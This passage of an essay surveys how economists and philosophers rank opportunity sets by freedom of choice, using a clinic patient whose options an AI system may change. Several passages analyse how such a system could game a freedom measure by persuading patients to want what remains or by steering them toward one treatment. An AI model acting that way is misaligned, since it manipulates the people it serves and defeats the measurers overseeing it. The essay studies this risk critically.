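| Most dissimilar pair | an ordering of the pairs | surgery and waiting | two brands | surgery and waiting |
| Attributes | attributes and their weights | 120 | 54 | 120 |

Every rule now ranks Copies below Before, which fixes the first problem with counting. The second problem remains. None of the rules distinguishes Override from Before, because they compare only the treatments on the clinic's list, and that list is the same in both.

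The range rule could reflect the loss if the measurer described each option by what the patient can expect after asking for it. Klemisch-Ahlert already allows for lotteries and represents them by their expected characteristics. In Override, the lottery decides half the time, so each corner of the triangle moves halfway towards the centre. The smaller triangle fits inside the original, so Override ranks below Before. But to draw the smaller triangle, the measurer must know how often the system ignores the patient, which the clinic's list does not show. The grouping rule would probably still give three, since the patient's three requests lead to clearly different odds.

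Diversity also has little to do with how good the options are. Bervoets and Gravel mention being beheaded at dawn, which, however much it differs from the alternative, is worse under every preference a reasonable person might have. If the clinic replaced the drug with bloodletting, the patient would still have three groups of options but would have lost the treatment they wanted.

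## Ranking options by what a person wants now

A ranking can reflect the switch from the drug to bloodletting only if it takes account of what the patient wants. Economists usually do this with indirect utility, which gives an opportunity set the value of its best option. Under this rule, A ≽ B if the person likes some option in A at least as much as every option in B. Suppose from now on that the patient prefers the drug to surgery and surgery to waiting. Replacing the drug with bloodletting then lowers the set's value from the drug's to surgery's.

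By the same rule, Copies is exactly as good as Before, because the drug is still available. Even a clinic that offered nothing but one brand of the drug would tie with both.

### Why unchosen options lose their value

Foster proves that indirect utility is the only transitive ranking that meets four axioms. Two of them are already familiar from the analysis of counting: weak monotonicity, and independence for adding options but not for removing them. The other two are new:

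- Extension: {a} ≽ {b} exactly when the person finds a at least as good as b.
- Composition: if {a} gives at least as much freedom as B, and at least as much as {d}, then it gives at least as much as B and d together.

Extension replaces anonymity and ranks single-option sets by preference. If the drug is preferred to surgery, a patient who can have only the drug counts as freer than one who can have only surgery. Independence cannot cover removing the same option from two sets, because sets that tie on a shared favourite may no longer tie once that option is removed.

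To prove this, let a be the best option in A and b the best option in B. By the extension axiom, {a} gives at least as much freedom as {x} for every x in A. Composition lets us combine these options one at a time, so {a} ≽ A. Independence extends monotonicity from pairs to larger sets, so A ≽ {a} as well. A therefore ties with {a}, and B ties with {b} in the same way. So A and B rank in the same order as {a} and {b}, which the extension axiom ranks by comparing a with b.

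The composition axiom removes the value of unchosen options. Foster shows this with a person who is indifferent between all options. For this person, the extension axiom amounts to anonymity, and without composition the axioms would still allow ranking sets by their number of options, up to a ceiling. Composition excludes every ceiling above one, because with a higher ceiling {a} ties with {c} and with {d} but ranks below {c, d}. Anyone who thinks that unchosen options matter therefore has to reject composition.

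Like other freedom rankings, indirect utility assumes that the person chooses. In Override, a lottery chooses half the time, so a fair valuation has to use expected values, which require numerical utilities. If the drug is worth 10 to the patient, surgery 4 and waiting 1, asking for the drug has an expected value of 7.5 in Override and 10 in Before and Copies. Unlike the diversity rules, indirect utility with expected values detects the loss in Override but misses the one in Copies.

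### Combining quality with number

One remedy is to also give some weight to the number of options. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking opportunity sets*, characterised four rules that do this. They intended the rules to rank sets by a person's overall well-being, which they took to depend on both utility and freedom.

- Quality first: compare the best options, and use the number of options to break ties.
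- Number first: compare the number of options, and use the best options to break ties.
- Both at once: A ≽ B only if A is at least as good on both counts. If the two counts disagree, the sets stay unranked.
- Best, then second best: compare the best options, then the second-best options, and so on until there is a difference. If one set runs out of options first, it ranks lower.

Amartya Sen proposed a related rule in 1991, under which A ≽ B if each option in B can be paired with its own option in A that is at least as good. The table shows which set each rule ranks higher when a person prefers x to y and y to z.

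| Rule | {x} or {y, z} | {x, y} or {x, z} | {x, z} or {x} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | {x} | tie | tie |
| Quality first | {x} | tie | {x, z} |
| Number first | {y, z} | tie | {x, z} |
| Both at once | unranked | tie | {x, z} |
| Best, then second best | {x} | {x, y} | {x, z} |
| Sen's pairing | unranked | {x, y} | {x, z} |

The incomplete rules still rank most pairs of sets. With five options and no ties in preference, Foster finds that requiring agreement on both criteria leaves about 10% of comparisons unranked, and Sen's pairing leaves about 15%.

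The last column shows that all the mixed rules satisfy strict monotonicity, so adding any option, even being beheaded at dawn, would raise a set's rank. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) proposes a rule that compares sets by their best options and breaks ties by counting only the options that are equally best. Under this rule, adding beheading to a set of twelve equally good options doesn't change its rank, but removing one of the twelve lowers it.

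None of these refinements helps with Copies. If the patient finds all five brands equally good, they all rank Copies above Before, as counting did, whereas indirect utility at least ranked the two equal. The best options in the two situations are equally good, but Copies has more options. Its second-best option is also better, because the patient prefers another brand of the drug to surgery. Under Sen's pairing, each treatment in Before can be matched with a different brand in Copies that is at least as good. Under Potoms and Lauwers' rule, Copies has five equally best options and Before has one.

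Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, avoid this by looking at what the options offer instead of how many there are. They represent each option as a point with a score on every dimension of welfare, and v(a) is the value that the person gives to point a. A set covers every point that one of its options equals or beats on all dimensions. Its score is

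Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over the region that A covers,

where φ is a function that sets how much high-value points count compared with low-value ones. In their example there are two dimensions, and v is the sum of the two scores.

| Set | Options | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | 74.0 | 195 | **1,540** |
| B | eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a sum of 9 | **84.0** | 204 | 1,302 |
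| C | (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 83.6 | **210** | 1,476 |

The choice of φ changes which set ranks first. Squaring favours A, which contains the single most valuable option, and the square root favours B, whose value is spread evenly across its options. Fayard and colleagues leave methods for finding a person's φ to later work.

For the patient, the choice of φ affects only the size of the loss. Suppose the two dimensions are speed of relief and gentleness, with surgery the fastest treatment and waiting the gentlest. Five identical brands cover the same region as one brand, while surgery and waiting each extend it, so Before scores higher than Copies for any φ. This result comes from the measurer's choice of dimensions and does not depend on the patient's preference for the drug.

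### A survey about hospitals

*Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people value options they would not choose, using 4,902 participants in ten countries. Participants read about two identical men who each needed minor surgery and four days in hospital. Each man's insurance plan gave him a list of one to three hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. For 15 pairs of lists, participants judged who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and who had the better plan overall. The researchers inferred that a participant valued freedom for itself if they preferred a plan that they thought gave more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's.

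The average participant saw a conflict of this kind in about seven of the 15 comparisons and sided with freedom in 48% of those conflicts. Of the participants who saw at least one such conflict, 85% sided with freedom at least once and 58% at least three times. Of those who at some point judged that the freer plan's best hospital was worse than the other plan's, 34% still preferred the freer plan at least once.

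When each man had only one hospital, rated 80% on both counts for one man and 60% for the other, 55% of participants said that the men were equally free, as the anonymity axiom requires. Another 42% thought that the man with the better hospital was freer, which fits the extension axiom. Ferreira and colleagues also matched each participant to the rule that best fitted their answers. Rules based mainly on counting fitted 68% of participants when they judged freedom and 16% when they judged which plan was better. Indirect utility or its variants fitted 11% and 37%, respectively.

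Support for extra options weakened when they were very bad. In one comparison, the longer list added a hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort to two good ones. Of the participants, 55% thought the longer list gave more freedom, but only 25% thought it made the plan better, and 28% thought it made the plan worse. Another 15% thought the shorter list gave more freedom. The headline figures also include people who thought this and preferred the shorter list as a plan. Their answers show that they care about freedom, but hardly that they value options they wouldn't use.

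Similarity made little difference. When the added hospital was much like the two already on the list, 73% of participants said it increased freedom, compared with 75% when it was clearly different. Many people might therefore say that Copies offers more freedom than Before, although two hospitals with similar ratings still differ more than two brands of the same drug.

*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, treats the answers as views about policy, since participants were judging other people's plans. People may want something different for themselves. The paper discusses a 2020 laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which participants valued a menu less than its best item alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, by Freundt and Herz, however, found that people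 in nine countries valued making their own choice even when it brought them no other benefit. The strength of this preference varied greatly between countries, whereas the answers about hospitals were similar everywhere.

### Changing the wants instead of the options

Any ranking based on present preferences faces a further problem when those preferences change. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all universities that teach medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming. The objection has four steps:

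1. How much freedom a set gives depends only on how good its best option is by the person's present preferences.
2. People who lose their favourite option sometimes come to prefer one that they still have.
3. So once Bob prefers farming, being able only to farm gives him as much freedom as having both careers open.
4. But Bob has not regained any freedom just by ceasing to want what he cannot have.

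Few would deny that people adapt in this way, so we must either accept that Bob has regained his freedom or give up the idea that freedom depends only on the best option. Some, such as Stoics and Buddhists, accept the first, because they regard deliberately giving up a desire as a kind of liberation. Costella agrees with Ian Carter, who argues that liberals would not call this freedom because it can hide oppression.

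The objection is more serious for AI systems, because a system can itself change the patient's preferences. A system that aims to maximise the patient's indirect utility can offer better treatments, or it can persuade the patient to like the existing ones. In Override, persuading the patient that surgery is as good as the drug would raise the value of surgery from 4 to 10 and the expected value of asking for the drug from 7.5 to 8.5, even though the system would ignore the patient just as often as before.

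*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human preferences and values. If success means only satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency looks the same as one that has shaped what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want.

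Judging the patient's options by the preferences they had before the system arrived, as Oberman does, removes this incentive. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the patient learns about a side effect of the drug and now wants surgery, losing the option of surgery would be no loss by their old preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each one either leads to unwanted influence or is too cautious.

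Another reply replaces a person's actual preferences with those that a reasonable person might have. Costella objects that nobody agrees on what counts as reasonable, and that deriving reasonable preferences from a person's deeper values requires knowledge that observers rarely have. Costella's own reply drops the idea that only the best option counts, but keeps the person's all-things-considered preferences, meaning how they rank the options after weighing everything that matters to them in the choice.

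On this view, freedom is valuable partly because people express who they are by turning options down. An unchosen option matters in this way if the person can compare it with their favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and does not find it worse in every respect they care about. Bob now ranks medicine below farming, but medicine may still seem better to him in some respects. According to the main philosophical accounts, people who adapt change how much weight they give to their concerns, or weigh them badly, but each concern still favours the same option. So whether or not Bob has adapted, medicine still matters, and he has two options that matter when both careers are open and one when only farming is.

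This version also gives better results in the patient example. Surgery brings faster relief than the drug and waiting is gentler, so all three treatments in Before count. The five brands in Copies count as one if the patient is indifferent between them. Being beheaded at dawn never counts, because it is worse in every respect. However, this version requires the measurer to know something about the patient's concerns as well as their overall ranking.

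The reply depends on those concerns still favouring different options. Costella describes a woman in a conservative society who has come to find a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect. Being able to wear one might still add to her freedom, but it would not count under Costella's conditions. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation and treats it as a separate problem. An AI system could also cause it by convincing the patient that surgery is worse than the drug in every respect. Surgery would then stop counting, and the system could withdraw it without any measured loss, whereas surgery would still count if the system had only persuaded the patient to care less about speed.

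## Ranking options by what a person might come to want

A patient whom an AI system has talked out of surgery may later want it after all, and it will then matter a great deal whether the clinic still offers it. An unchosen option can therefore be valuable to someone who cares only about the treatment they end up with, provided they don't yet know which one they will want.

### Set first, preference next, choice last

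The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people in this position. They first get an opportunity set, then find out what they want, and finally pick the option that suits them best. For example, someone who buys health insurance gets a fixed list of hospitals, perhaps years before they know what they will need from one.

Kreps shows that a complete, transitive ranking of sets looks as if it came from uncertainty about future tastes exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is monotonicity, and the second is that if adding the options in B to A makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after A has gained other options. Any such ranking can be reproduced by giving each possible future preference a probability and a utility function, and valuing each set by the expected utility of its best option.

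Indirect utility meets both conditions, since it is the case where a person is certain of their future preference. Under indirect utility, two sets combined are only as good as the better one, but Kreps also allows the combination to be strictly better than either. For example, a patient who might come to want surgery or the drug has reason to prefer a clinic that offers both to a clinic that offers only one.

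The ranking does not reveal how likely the person thinks each preference is. Halving the probability of a preference and doubling its utilities leaves the value of every set unchanged. Someone who pays extra for a plan that covers surgery may think they will probably need it, or may think they probably won't but that coverage would be very important if they did. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, identified the list of possible preferences by having people choose among a richer range of objects, but those choices still don't separate a preference's probability from its intensity. Their model also allows for circumstances in which a person would rather have fewer options.

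### Better whatever the person turns out to want

Foster builds on this idea with a ranking called effective freedom, which uses a list of possible preferences but no probabilities. A set A gives at least as much effective freedom as B if, under every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B. It gives strictly more if A's best option is also better than B's under at least one preference. The best option in A can differ from one preference to another.

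Foster's example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who judges films by their dance scenes and fight scenes. On some evenings she wants dancing and no fights, and on others the reverse. Film w has the most dancing, z the most fighting, and x and y lie in between, with x closer to w. Kamala ranks the four films in opposite orders on the two kinds of evening, so she has no settled preference between any two. Yet {w, z} clearly gives her more effective freedom than {x, y}, because she prefers w to both x and y on a dance evening and z to both on a fight evening.

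An equivalent definition uses what Foster calls the effective opportunity set. An option belongs to the effective opportunity set of a set A if, whichever of the possible preferences the person turns out to have, A contains something at least as good. The option itself need not be in A. A gives at least as much effective freedom as B exactly when A's effective opportunity set contains B's.

Suppose the patient's possible options are surgery, waiting and the five brands, one of which is the drug in Before. Suppose also that patients never care about the brand and might come to want any of the three treatments most. The effective opportunity set of Before contains all seven options, since the one brand it offers is as good as the other four. The effective opportunity set of Copies contains only the five brands, because a patient who most wants surgery or waiting would find nothing as good there.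 Before therefore ranks strictly above Copies. Unlike the diversity rules, this argument doesn't require judging how similar the treatments are.

The result depends on the list of preferences. If the only preference on it puts the drug first, effective freedom is the same as indirect utility, and Before and Copies tie. If the list instead contains every possible ordering of the seven options, including those that put a particular brand first, no option can substitute for another. Each effective opportunity set is then the original set, so effective freedom reduces to set inclusion and leaves Before and Copies unranked.

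Foster fills such gaps by counting the options in the effective opportunity sets. If only one preference is possible, this changes nothing, because indirect utility leaves no gaps. If every preference is possible, the method gives the counting ranking, so Copies beats Before by five to three. The method therefore reduces to counting when nothing is known about a person's wants, and to indirect utility when they are fully known. When patients are indifferent between brands but might want any treatment, Before beats Copies by seven to five.

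Even modest agreement between the preferences changes the ranking. In an example that Foster adapts from Sen, three options are good and three are bad, and every preference puts all the good ones above all the bad ones but may otherwise order them in any way. Any set with a good option then ranks above any set without one. When two sets both contain good options, the bad ones don't affect how the sets rank, so adding beheading at dawn to the patient's three treatments would not increase effective freedom.

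Effective freedom satisfies the composition axiom. When only one preference counted, that axiom removed the value of unchosen options, but this result relied on a single ranking of all the options. If the patient might prefer either surgery or the drug, {surgery} and {drug} are unranked, so composition no longer makes {drug} as good as {surgery, drug}. Foster shows that adding a group of new options strictly increases effective freedom whenever the new group and the old set are unranked against each other.

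### Averaging over possible preferences

The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed in 1995 that freedom has to rest on several possible preferences, but thought that a usable concept "must lead to a complete ordering". His measure, as Foster presents it, follows Kreps in adding probabilities:

U(A) = p₁u₁(A) + p₂u₂(A) + … + pₘuₘ(A),

where pⱼ is the probability that the person will have preference j, and uⱼ(A) is the utility of A's best option under that preference. POWER, a measure from reinforcement learning, applies the same construction to reward functions. In the film example, suppose the two moods are equally likely.

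| Films on offer | Best utility, dance evening | Best utility, fight evening | Arrow's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| {w} | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| {y} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {z} | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| {y, z} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {w, y} | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| {w, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| {w, y, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The two middle columns also give the effective freedom ranking, under which one set beats another if it is at least as high in both columns and higher in one. So {w, z} beats {w, y} under both measures, and adding y to {w, z} makes no difference under either. Effective freedom does not rank the single films against each other, but they tie at 0 under Arrow's measure.

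Foster points out that such forced ties have a drawback. {w} and {z} tie, but adding y to each gives {w, y} a score of 2.5 and {y, z} a score of 1.5. Arrow's measure therefore violates even the weak form of independence that covers only adding options. It also violates composition, because {y} scores as high as {w} and as high as {z}, but lower than {w, z}. The score for a single film is an average, so it doesn't show when the film is good, and that determines how well two films complement each other.

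Small changes in the probabilities can also break the ties. If Kamala wants dancing on 60% of evenings, w scores 1, y 0 and z −0.6. If she wants it on 40%, the order reverses and the scores are −1, 0 and 0.6. However, {w, z} scores higher than {y} whatever the probabilities are. Foster proves that, for any sets A and B, A scores at least as high as B under every possible set of probabilities exactly when A gives at least as much effective freedom. Someone who trusts a rough range of probabilities can take a middle course and accept only the comparisons that hold throughout that range.

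Suppose the patient is equally likely to favour each of the three treatments, and that the favourite is worth 1 and anything else 0. Before scores 1, because the favourite is always available. Copies scores 1/3, because it contains the favourite only if the favourite is the drug. Override scores 2/3, because a patient who asks for their favourite gets it with probability 2/3. Arrow's measure therefore falls in both cases. It also ranks Override above Copies. Effective freedom cannot do this, because a patient who turns out to want the drug is better off in Copies, while one who wants surgery is better off in Override.

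Foster shows that Arrow's measure can also rank sets the same way counting does, if every ordering of the options is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it equals or beats, including itself. With the seven options above, any set of three then scores 6 and any set of five scores about 6.7, so Copies again ranks higher. But if every ordering is equally likely, a patient is as likely to rank surgery between two brands of the same drug as to rank it above both, or to rank it below both. Foster takes the result as a sign of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are.

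In *Freedom and Social Choice*, Arrow (2006) still supported the flexibility view of freedom, though only "mildly". One reason for caution is that the measure needs utilities that are comparable across preferences. In the patient's case, giving each favourite a value of 1 assumes that missing out on surgery is as bad for someone who wants it as missing out on the drug is for someone who wants that. If surgery would save the life of the person who wants it, and the drug would only spare the other person some discomfort, the same 1/3 understates the loss in Copies.

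### When people learn what they want too late

Both measures assume that people know what they want by the time they choose. This assumption often fails in medicine. A patient may find out how much they mind the long recovery only after an operation, when they can no longer choose the drug instead.

Sen proposed a stricter relation that suits this case. A ranks at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every possible preference. Under effective freedom, the option in A that is at least as good as everything in B can change with the preference. In the film example, Sen's relation does not rank {w, z} against {x, y}, because neither w nor z is at least as good as both of the other films on both kinds of evening.

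The stricter relation ranks Before above Copies if patients don't care about brands, because the drug in Before is as good as every brand in Copies under any preference. But it does not rank Before above {surgery, waiting}, because no single treatment in Before is at least as good as both under every preference. An AI system could therefore withdraw the drug without this counting as a loss under the relation. For the same reason, the relation does not rank Before as equal to itself. Foster notes that it also violates monotonicity, which makes it awkward as a freedom ranking.

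Some comparisons that it leaves open depend on how the person deals with uncertainty. Suppose Kamala has to buy her ticket before she knows her mood, and picks the film whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −5 for w, 0 for y and −3 for z, so she picks y if it is available. This makes {w, y, z} better for her than {w, z}, although the two tie if she can wait until evening to choose. A safe option that nobody would choose with full knowledge can be the most important one on the list. Waiting might be such an option for patients, because it usually leaves the other treatments open.

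Timing matters when an AI system acts quickly on a person's behalf. If the system books a treatment as soon as the patient registers, the patient gets no benefit from being able to change their mind, even if all three treatments are on the list. This case would get the same effective freedom score as Before unless the measurer also records when the choice becomes final.

### Preferences a reasonable person might have

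The list can include preferences the patient is unlikely to have. In *On Preference and Freedom*, Pattanaik and Xu (1998) followed Jones and Sugden in using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. One of their rules counts the options in a set that are best under at least one reasonable preference.

Sen's example of the walker shows why this rule needs refining. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, {hop}, {walk} and {walk, hop} each contain one option that is best for somebody, so all three tie. The rule implies that someone who could only hop would gain no freedom by becoming able to walk. A second rule by Pattanaik and Xu corrects this by not counting any option that every reasonable person would find worse than something in the other set. Hopping is then not counted when {hop} is compared with {walk, hop}, so {walk, hop} wins by one to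 zero.

Neither rule gives the right answer for Copies. A reasonable patient who wants the drug finds all five brands equally good, so under the first rule all five are joint best options and Copies beats Before by five to three. The second rule does not help, because a patient who wants the drug would not find any of the brands worse than the one in Before. Using reasonable preferences is therefore not enough to solve the problem of copies. Effective freedom solves it by measuring how good a set's best option is under each preference, since having five equally good options does not improve the best one.

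Another way to discount copies is to check whether removing an option from a set would leave the person with less freedom. Puppe (1996), in *An Axiomatic Approach to "Preference for Freedom of Choice"*, called the option essential if it would. All three treatments in Before are essential if each might turn out to be the favourite. No brand in Copies is essential, because the patient could lose any one of them and still have the others.

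This can mislead anyone who checks options one at a time. Suppose a clinic offers surgery and two brands of the drug. Neither brand is essential, so an AI system that removed every non-essential option at once would leave the patient with only surgery. To avoid this, it would have to check again after each removal, because removing one brand makes the other essential. Puppe's theory excludes cases like Copies by requiring every set to have at least one essential option.

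Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, connect essential options to lists of preferences. They use two conditions. An option that is essential in a set must stay essential in every smaller set that contains it, and removing non-essential options must never make another option essential. Given Puppe's requirement, both conditions hold exactly when there is a list of preferences under which the essential options are the ones that are best for at least one preference. A measurer could therefore start from judgements about which losses reduce freedom and work back to a list of preferences. Nehring and Puppe, in *On the Multi-Preference Approach to Evaluating Opportunities*, use Kreps's theorem for a similar purpose.

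Ranking sets by their essential options is harder. Puppe and Xu pool the options of the two sets, find which are essential in the pool, and rank the set with more of them higher. This rule can produce cycles. For example, there might be three old drugs, two kinds of operation, and a new drug that makes the old drugs pointless but not the operations. The old drugs beat the operations by three to two, the operations beat the new drug by two to one, and the new drug beats the old drugs by one to zero. Puppe and Xu prove that the rule avoids cycles only if the essential options are always the best ones under a single ordering, with ties allowed. They conclude that a good ranking probably needs more information than which options are essential.

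### Whose preferences, and how likely

Puppe and Xu mention that the list of preferences might describe one person's different selves, everyone in the person's society, or what any reasonable person could want. These readings can give different results for the same patient. If a patient's religion forbids surgery and they are certain never to give it up, then on the first reading the option of surgery adds nothing to their flexibility. But other people could reasonably want surgery, so on the third reading withdrawing it would still reduce the patient's freedom. That conclusion is odd for this patient, but less odd if the aim is to judge a clinic that serves thousands of people.

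The third reading also requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Costella describes Constanze Binder's attempt to avoid this by starting from the person's own identities or deeper values. One option ranks above another if the person ranks it no lower under any of these identities, and every complete ordering consistent with that partial ranking counts as reasonable. For example, a patient might prefer the drug as a parent, because it avoids a hospital stay, and surgery as a runner, because it works faster. If the patient ranks waiting last under both identities, some reasonable preferences put surgery first and others put the drug first, but none put waiting first. The clinic could then withdraw waiting without reducing this patient's effective freedom. Whether that is acceptable depends on knowing the patient's identities well, and Costella doubts that even the patient always knows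 them well.

A long list of preferences protects minorities but makes comparisons harder. One preference for a brand that Before doesn't stock is enough to leave Before and Copies unranked. Such a preference can have a good reason, as it does for the patient who cannot tolerate lactose. Arrow's measure is less affected by rare cases. If 1% of patients need that brand and the other 99% are evenly divided between the three treatments, Before scores 0.99 and Copies 0.34. But because the measure averages across patients, losing a treatment that only 2% of them want barely lowers the score, even though it may be the only loss that matters to those patients.

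The probabilities also affect which kind of interference looks worse. In the table, each patient's favourite is the drug, surgery or waiting, and only the favourite has any value.

| Chance that the patient will want the drug most | Before | Copies | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 9/10 | 1 | 9/10 | 2/3 |
| certain | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Once the chance of wanting the drug exceeds 2/3, Copies scores higher than Override. If the measurer estimates the probabilities from what patients now want, an AI system can improve its score in Copies without adding any treatments. It can persuade nearly all patients to want the drug, and the measured loss almost disappears. This is the problem of adapted preferences again, because the probabilities depend on preferences that the system can change.

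Effective freedom is safer in this respect, because it counts surgery as long as at least one preference on the list ranks it first, however unlikely that preference has become. It still would not detect the persuasion. Foster observes that nature, the person or even the person's mother might determine which preference emerges, and deliberately leaves this out of the measure. A system that kept all three treatments available but steered every patient towards the drug would score the same as Before.

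Fixing the list and the probabilities before the AI system is introduced would stop it from improving its score through persuasion. But like judging by a patient's old preferences, this would ignore good reasons for changing one's mind, such as a trial showing that surgery does not work. If the AI system had run the trial, someone else would need to check the result before removing surgery from the list of things a patient might want.

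## Capability sets

Two patients can have the same list of treatments and want the same things from life, yet not be equally free to choose. Suppose one follows the clinic's explanations easily and has a partner at home. The other cannot understand them and lives alone, so surgery, which requires weeks of help after discharge, is not really an option. Every ranking described so far would miss this difference because it starts from the list. The capability approach, which Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further, starts from what people can actually do and be.

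### From resources to ways of living

Functionings are the states and activities that make up a life, such as being well nourished, travelling or having an education. A person's capability set is an opportunity set containing every combination of functionings that the person can really achieve, so each option in it is a whole way of living. *[CA 01]: Functionings and capabilities* (2014) explains that Sen's earliest work uses "capability" for the whole set, so each person has only one, while Nussbaum and many others use the word for each potential functioning.

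What people can do with their resources depends on personal, social and environmental conversion factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates these with Sen's example of two people with equal resources, one of whom has a disability. If both have 1,000 euros a month and one needs a wheelchair that costs 200, she has 800 left for everything else, and even the full 1,000 would not get her into a building that has only stairs. Similarly, a formal right may not give someone a real freedom, for example if they have the right to vote but have no car and live 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station.

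Using Italian household data, Farina, Peluso and Savaglio (2003) found in *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings* that very poor health combined with very little education was more common in the south than in the north among people in the poorest two fifths by income.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write the conversion as a formula, adapting Sen's notation:

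b = f(x; s, c),

where x lists the person's resources, s the conditions of their society and c their own characteristics. The function f is one way of using the resources, and b is the combination of functionings that results. At any given moment, people can choose f and, within limits, x, but they have to take s and c as they are. Going through every available choice of x and f gives the capability set, Q. An AI system can therefore shrink Q without removing anything from a list of options. If it does someone's reading for years, for example, the skill may fade, and c changes for the worse.

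### Ranking by size

If more of each functioning is better, a way of living is a point in space and a capability set is a region. Xu (2002), in *Functioning, capability and the standard of living*, treats the standard of living as a ranking of such regions. This work usually assumes that someone who can reach a point can also reach every point below it. Farina and colleagues give the example of cooking spaghetti, where someone who can cook it carefully can also cook it with less care. Under this assumption, duplicates and inferior options add nothing to a region.

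Inclusion still leaves regions unranked when they overlap. Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, fills these gaps for the simplest kind of region, in which a person trades one thing for another at a constant rate. With two functionings, the region is a triangle. Xu uses three axioms:

- Symmetry: swapping the amounts of the two functionings leaves freedom unchanged.
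- Monotonicity: a larger region that contains a smaller one gives strictly more freedom.
- Invariance to scaling: multiplying one functioning by the same positive number in both regions does not change how they rank.

Together, the symmetry, scaling and monotonicity axioms imply that capability sets are ranked by volume, which in two dimensions is area. Suppose Anna can attain at most 10 units of health or 4 of mobility, or any mixture along the line between, while Ben can attain at most 8 or 5. Each person's attainable combinations form a triangle with an area of 20. Doubling the mobility scale changes Anna's limits to 10 and 8 and Ben's to 8 and 10. The triangles are now mirror images, so they tie by symmetry. The scaling axiom implies that they also tied before the doubling. The same argument works for any two triangles of equal area. If Anna's triangle were larger, it could be shrunk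 until its area matched Ben's. The original would rank above the shrunken version by monotonicity, and therefore above Ben's.

Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, finds "one and a half" of the three axioms open to dispute and proposes another measure, the distance from the origin to the point where a fixed ray crosses the region's edge. Along the ray where health equals mobility, Anna reaches 2.9 of each and Ben 3.1, so Ben is freer by this measure. With a ray closer to the health axis, Anna would be freer. Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, study volume for a much wider class of regions and conclude that volume works as a freedom ranking only under "quite unusual conditions".

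Symmetry is the easiest axiom to doubt. Fayard and colleagues object that it ignores how much the person cares about each functioning. The scaling axiom ensures that changing units, such as from days to weeks, doesn't affect the ranking, but stretching a scale unevenly still can. The same problem arose for ranges of doses. A life that scores zero on any axis also adds no volume, so a treatment that left the patient with no independence would add nothing, however many years of life it gave.

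### Reference points and best lives

Other rules measure how far a set extends beyond a reference point. Gaertner and Xu (2011), in *Reference-dependent rankings of sets in characteristics space*, apply this idea to goods described by their characteristics, an approach that the economist Kelvin Lancaster introduced. They assume that a person evaluates expansions of the set from the reference point. In their work on human development, this point can be a poverty line or the current average.

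Fayard and colleagues present a version that is easy to calculate. If the set contains the reference point, its score is the distance the person could move beyond that point in every direction that lowers neither functioning. If not, its score is minus the distance to the nearest attainable point below the reference. The table applies this rule, with the reference at (4, 4), to the three sets they used to compare functions φ. It also gives each set's area and its best life, where a life's value is the sum of its two scores.

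| Set | Ways of living | Area | Distance from (4, 4) | Best life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | 30 | −1 | **13** |
| B | eight, from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | **36** | 0 | 9 |
| C | (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 35 | **1** | 12 |

Each rule ranks a different set first. A contains the best single life but falls short of the reference on the second functioning. B is the largest set, but someone at (4, 4) in B could gain a unit of either functioning and not both, while in C they could gain a unit of both. Moving the reference to (7, 2) puts A first with a score of 1, followed by B with 0 and C with −2, so whoever sets the reference can decide the ranking.

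Farina and colleagues derive a related rule from axioms. They fix a target and rank sets by how close their nearest point is to it, except when both sets contain the target. For each functioning, their freedom axiom requires the part of a set that matters to include lives with a little more of that functioning, and less of the others, than the nearest point has. But the ranking depends only on the nearest point. An AI system could remove many of the other lives without changing the set's rank, so the rule is better at measuring a society's progress toward a standard than how much choice its members have.

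### Which functionings count

Someone has to choose the axes for all these rules. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum argues that capabilities can support a conception of justice only if we specify which ones matter most. Her list has ten entries. Three concern the body (staying alive, being healthy and being safe from assault) and three concern the mind (using one's senses and imagination, having emotions, and practical reason). The other four are ties to other people, a relationship with animals and nature, play, and some control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum intends the list as a set of minimum guarantees for a constitution.

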